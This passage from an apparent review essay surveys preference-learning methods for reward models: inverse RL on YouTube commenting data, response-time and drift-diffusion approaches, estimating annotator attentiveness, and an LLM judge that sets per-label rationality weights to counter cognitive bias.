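In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) applied this approach to about 140,000 YouTube videos posted between 2007 and 2015. They treated the viewers of each type of video as a single decision maker. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. Each of the six possible actions paired a high or low number of comments after two days with a positive, neutral or negative balance of likes and dislikes.

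They first grouped the videos by title and thumbnail into four clusters, and compared gaming videos with other videos in each. Behaviour was consistent with some attention cost in all four clusters, but with the Shannon cost in only one. They then compared YouTube's 18 categories two at a time. Of the 153 pairs, 45 were consistent with some attention cost. These were all the possible pairs of ten categories, which contain 90% of the videos. Only two categories were consistent with the Shannon cost.

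Hoiles and colleagues argue that even the categories that failed came close to passing. On average, the failing pairs needed the inequalities relaxed by about 0.1% of the size of the estimated utilities. But the other pairs passed by an average of only 0.7%, so modest errors in the estimated choice probabilities might change some of the results.

Hoiles and colleagues report that their estimated utilities, which are higher for commenting on popular videos, predict commenting behaviour with 83% accuracy. They conclude that users prefer to comment on videos they perceive as popular. A simpler explanation is that popular videos have more viewers who might comment. In the same data, videos with ten times as many views have about 7.6 times as many comments, which is about a quarter fewer comments per view. A utility function for the whole audience can predict the total number of comments well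 without describing what any viewer wants. A chatbot developer who treated all users as one decision maker could make the same mistake.

### Using response times

The time a person takes to choose is easy to record, and it can reveal how large a difference they see between the options, which the choice alone does not. People usually decide faster when they see a larger difference. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show in *Time will tell* how to use this regularity to infer preferences without assuming a particular distribution of noise.

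Choices alone can mislead when a minority feels strongly. An earlier version of *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives the example of a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. Attitudes to risk vary so that people take the sure payment 60% of the time, yet the gamble has the higher average utility. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise, as the logit does, would wrongly conclude that the sure payment has the higher average utility.

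Their theorem compares how quickly people choose each option. Let p be the share choosing x over y, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices made by time t. The average utility of x is at least as high as that of y if

p F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) F_y(t) for every t

The condition is that, at every time t, at least as many people have chosen x as have chosen y. A choice made by time t corresponds to a utility difference above some size v, so differences larger than v must favour x at least as often as they favour y, whatever v is. Adding up over all values of v shows that the average difference cannot favour y. The analyst only needs to know that larger differences produce faster choices, not how a difference translates into seconds.

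When the usual models are right, this caution does not stop the learner from inferring a true preference for x. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from any model with symmetric noise, including the logit, satisfy the condition whenever x really is better.

If the noise is known to be symmetric, response times can also rank two options that nobody has compared. For example, people might choose z over x 80% of the time and z over y 60% of the time. If p is the share of choices that go to z, the response time to use is the one at the (1 − p)/p percentile of the choices of z, which is the 25th percentile against x and the 67th against y. By symmetry, this is the time people take when the difference they perceive is twice the average difference. If it is 6 seconds against x and 9 seconds against y, z's average advantage is larger over x than over y, so y is better than x.

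The second result would be risky to apply to chatbot answers because it compares times across pairs, and a pair of long answers takes more time to read regardless of the reward gap. The first result uses times from a single pair, so text length matters less.

### What a drift-diffusion model adds

Most of the recent work on preference learning with response times uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence about two options accumulates at an average rate v, with random noise. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold, +a for one option or −a for the other. The log odds of the choice are 2av, so the model agrees with Bradley–Terry if v is the reward difference and a is one half for everyone.

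The average evidence at the moment of choice equals the rate v times the average time T. It is also a(2p − 1), because the person ends at +a with probability p and at −a otherwise. Therefore

v = a(2p − 1)/T

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a relation of this kind to let a model adapt to a new type of person from examples of their choices, without further training. It proves that no such method can adapt to every possible person from labels alone, and that adding response times removes this obstacle if people follow the drift-diffusion model. Its version of the drift-diffusion model uses the same threshold for everyone.

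*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models each annotator as having their own rewards. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer answer B by 3. B is better by 0.2 on average, but with a threshold of one half, annotators choose A 53% of the time. Response times reveal the minority's stronger preference, which the labels alone don't show. The annotators who prefer B take about two-thirds as long as the others to decide, and among the very fastest choices B leads by about three to two.

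Times can also show how careful people are. If the threshold is unknown, combining the formula for v with the log odds gives

v² = (log odds) × (2p − 1)/(2T)

Suppose annotators split 60–40 on each of two pairs but take four times as long over the second. The second pair then has half the rate v and twice the threshold, a difference that the labels alone would not show.

But v is the rate at which evidence arrives, which depends on how visible a difference is as well as how much it matters. If a program has a serious flaw on its fortieth line, evidence arrives slowly, as it would if the two programs were nearly equal. A designer can use response times to tell a careful annotator from a hasty one, but can't use them to tell a hidden difference from a small one without assuming that v measures reward. The model fails altogether if an annotator gives up after three lines and picks a program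 at random, because this fast choice does not reflect a large difference.

In Xing's analysis of the tilted-bar experiment, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Each response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, compared with 0.0001 bits for each label. Even so, it would take at least 29 response times to supply one bit. Xing argues that response times let a designer tell a near-tie from a large difference that people failed to see. The experiment doesn't test this, because all its differences were of the same visible kind.

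*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds response times to the training data, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them as a signal of how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* also cites earlier studies in which response times improved predictions of new choices, but cautions that the link between response time and strength of preference is complex.

### Estimating how attentive each annotator is

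Chatbot companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users, who have no particular reason to choose carefully. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to find the users who do choose carefully. The company generates the two answers with different models, one of which is known to be better overall. Attentive users should pick the better model's answers more often than users who click at random, who will pick them half the time.

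In their model, user j chooses the better model's answer with probability

½ + η_j(μ − ½)

where μ is the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive person would choose it, and η_j is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. Near an even split, η has almost the same effect as β. For large differences they diverge. A user with η = 0.5 never chooses the better answer more than 75% of the time, however obvious the difference, whereas β = 0.5 allows accuracy to approach 100%.

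The same identification problem arises here, because a user who picks the better model's answers 60% of the time may be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or may have an attentiveness of 0.2 with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore measure μ separately, using a few tens of comparisons labelled by experts. An algorithm then alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. They prove that its estimates converge to the true values as the numbers of users and labels grow. They also report that models improved when trained only on the labels of attentive users.

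A few dozen expert labels may not be enough to estimate a user's attentiveness precisely. If experts prefer the better model's answer in 70% of 30 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for μ runs from about 0.54 to 0.86. The attentiveness of a user who picks that model's answer 60% of the time could then be anything from 0.27 to 1.

Users who have made few choices are also hard to classify. Suppose μ is 0.7 and the company keeps everyone who picks the better model at least 12 times in 20. It would keep a quarter of the users who click at random and discard 11% of the fully attentive ones.

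The method assumes that μ is the same for all users, so it can mistake unusual tastes for inattention. Someone who carefully chooses the weaker model's answers because they are shorter will look like someone who clicks at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when this assumption fails. Grouping by topic would not separate people who ask similar questions but want different kinds of answer.

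Removing careless users also does not show which answers the remaining users skimmed. The model gives each user one level of attentiveness, so if a user who reads short answers closely and skims long ones passes the filter, the company will trust all of that user's labels equally.

### Setting β for each label

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, adjust β for each label instead of each person. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. They then set

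β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the probability at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. Labels that the judge considers biased have a low β and so less influence on the reward model.

Horter and colleagues tested this on two datasets of questions designed to trigger biases such as the gambler's fallacy. The larger dataset has about 29,000 questions. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer a fixed share of the time, trained reward models on these labels, and used the reward models to train a language model. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

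| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β and random ones did no better than β = 1 when there were three biased labels for each correct one. Adjusting β hardly affected performance on a separate test of truthfulness.

A short calculation explains the pattern. Suppose a question has n biased labels with multiplier β_b and one correct label with multiplier β_c, and let d be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one. Training minimises

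−log σ(β_c d) − n log σ(−β_b d)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). At d = 0, the slope of this expression is (nβ_b − β_c)/2. The correct answer therefore ends up with the higher reward exactly when β_c is more than n times β_b. A fixed β can never achieve this once biased labels are in the majority. The judge can, but it has to separate the two kinds of label more sharply as n rises.

The calculation also shows that β no longer measures attention here. In a model of choice, the probabilities of picking the two answers must sum to 1. If β is 0.9 when the annotator picks the correct answer and 0.2 when they pick the biased one, then at d = 1 the probabilities sum to 1.16. Horter and colleagues' β is a weight that depends on whether the judge approves of the choice, which lets it overrule a majority. In Xing's equation without defaults, by contrast, the majority always favours the better answer.

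The results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 point. On the larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used 20 questions with known answers for each type of bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts there. A designer would need similar checks for ordinary chatbot answers, where the correct choice is often less clear.

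Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism, but say they do so only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. That defence is reasonable for the gambler's fallacy but weaker for a disagreement about tone or politics, where an annotator may have a good reason that the model's judgement doesn't account for. If the model can find the flaw on the fortieth line of a program, the developer could show annotators the flaw and let them decide how much it matters.
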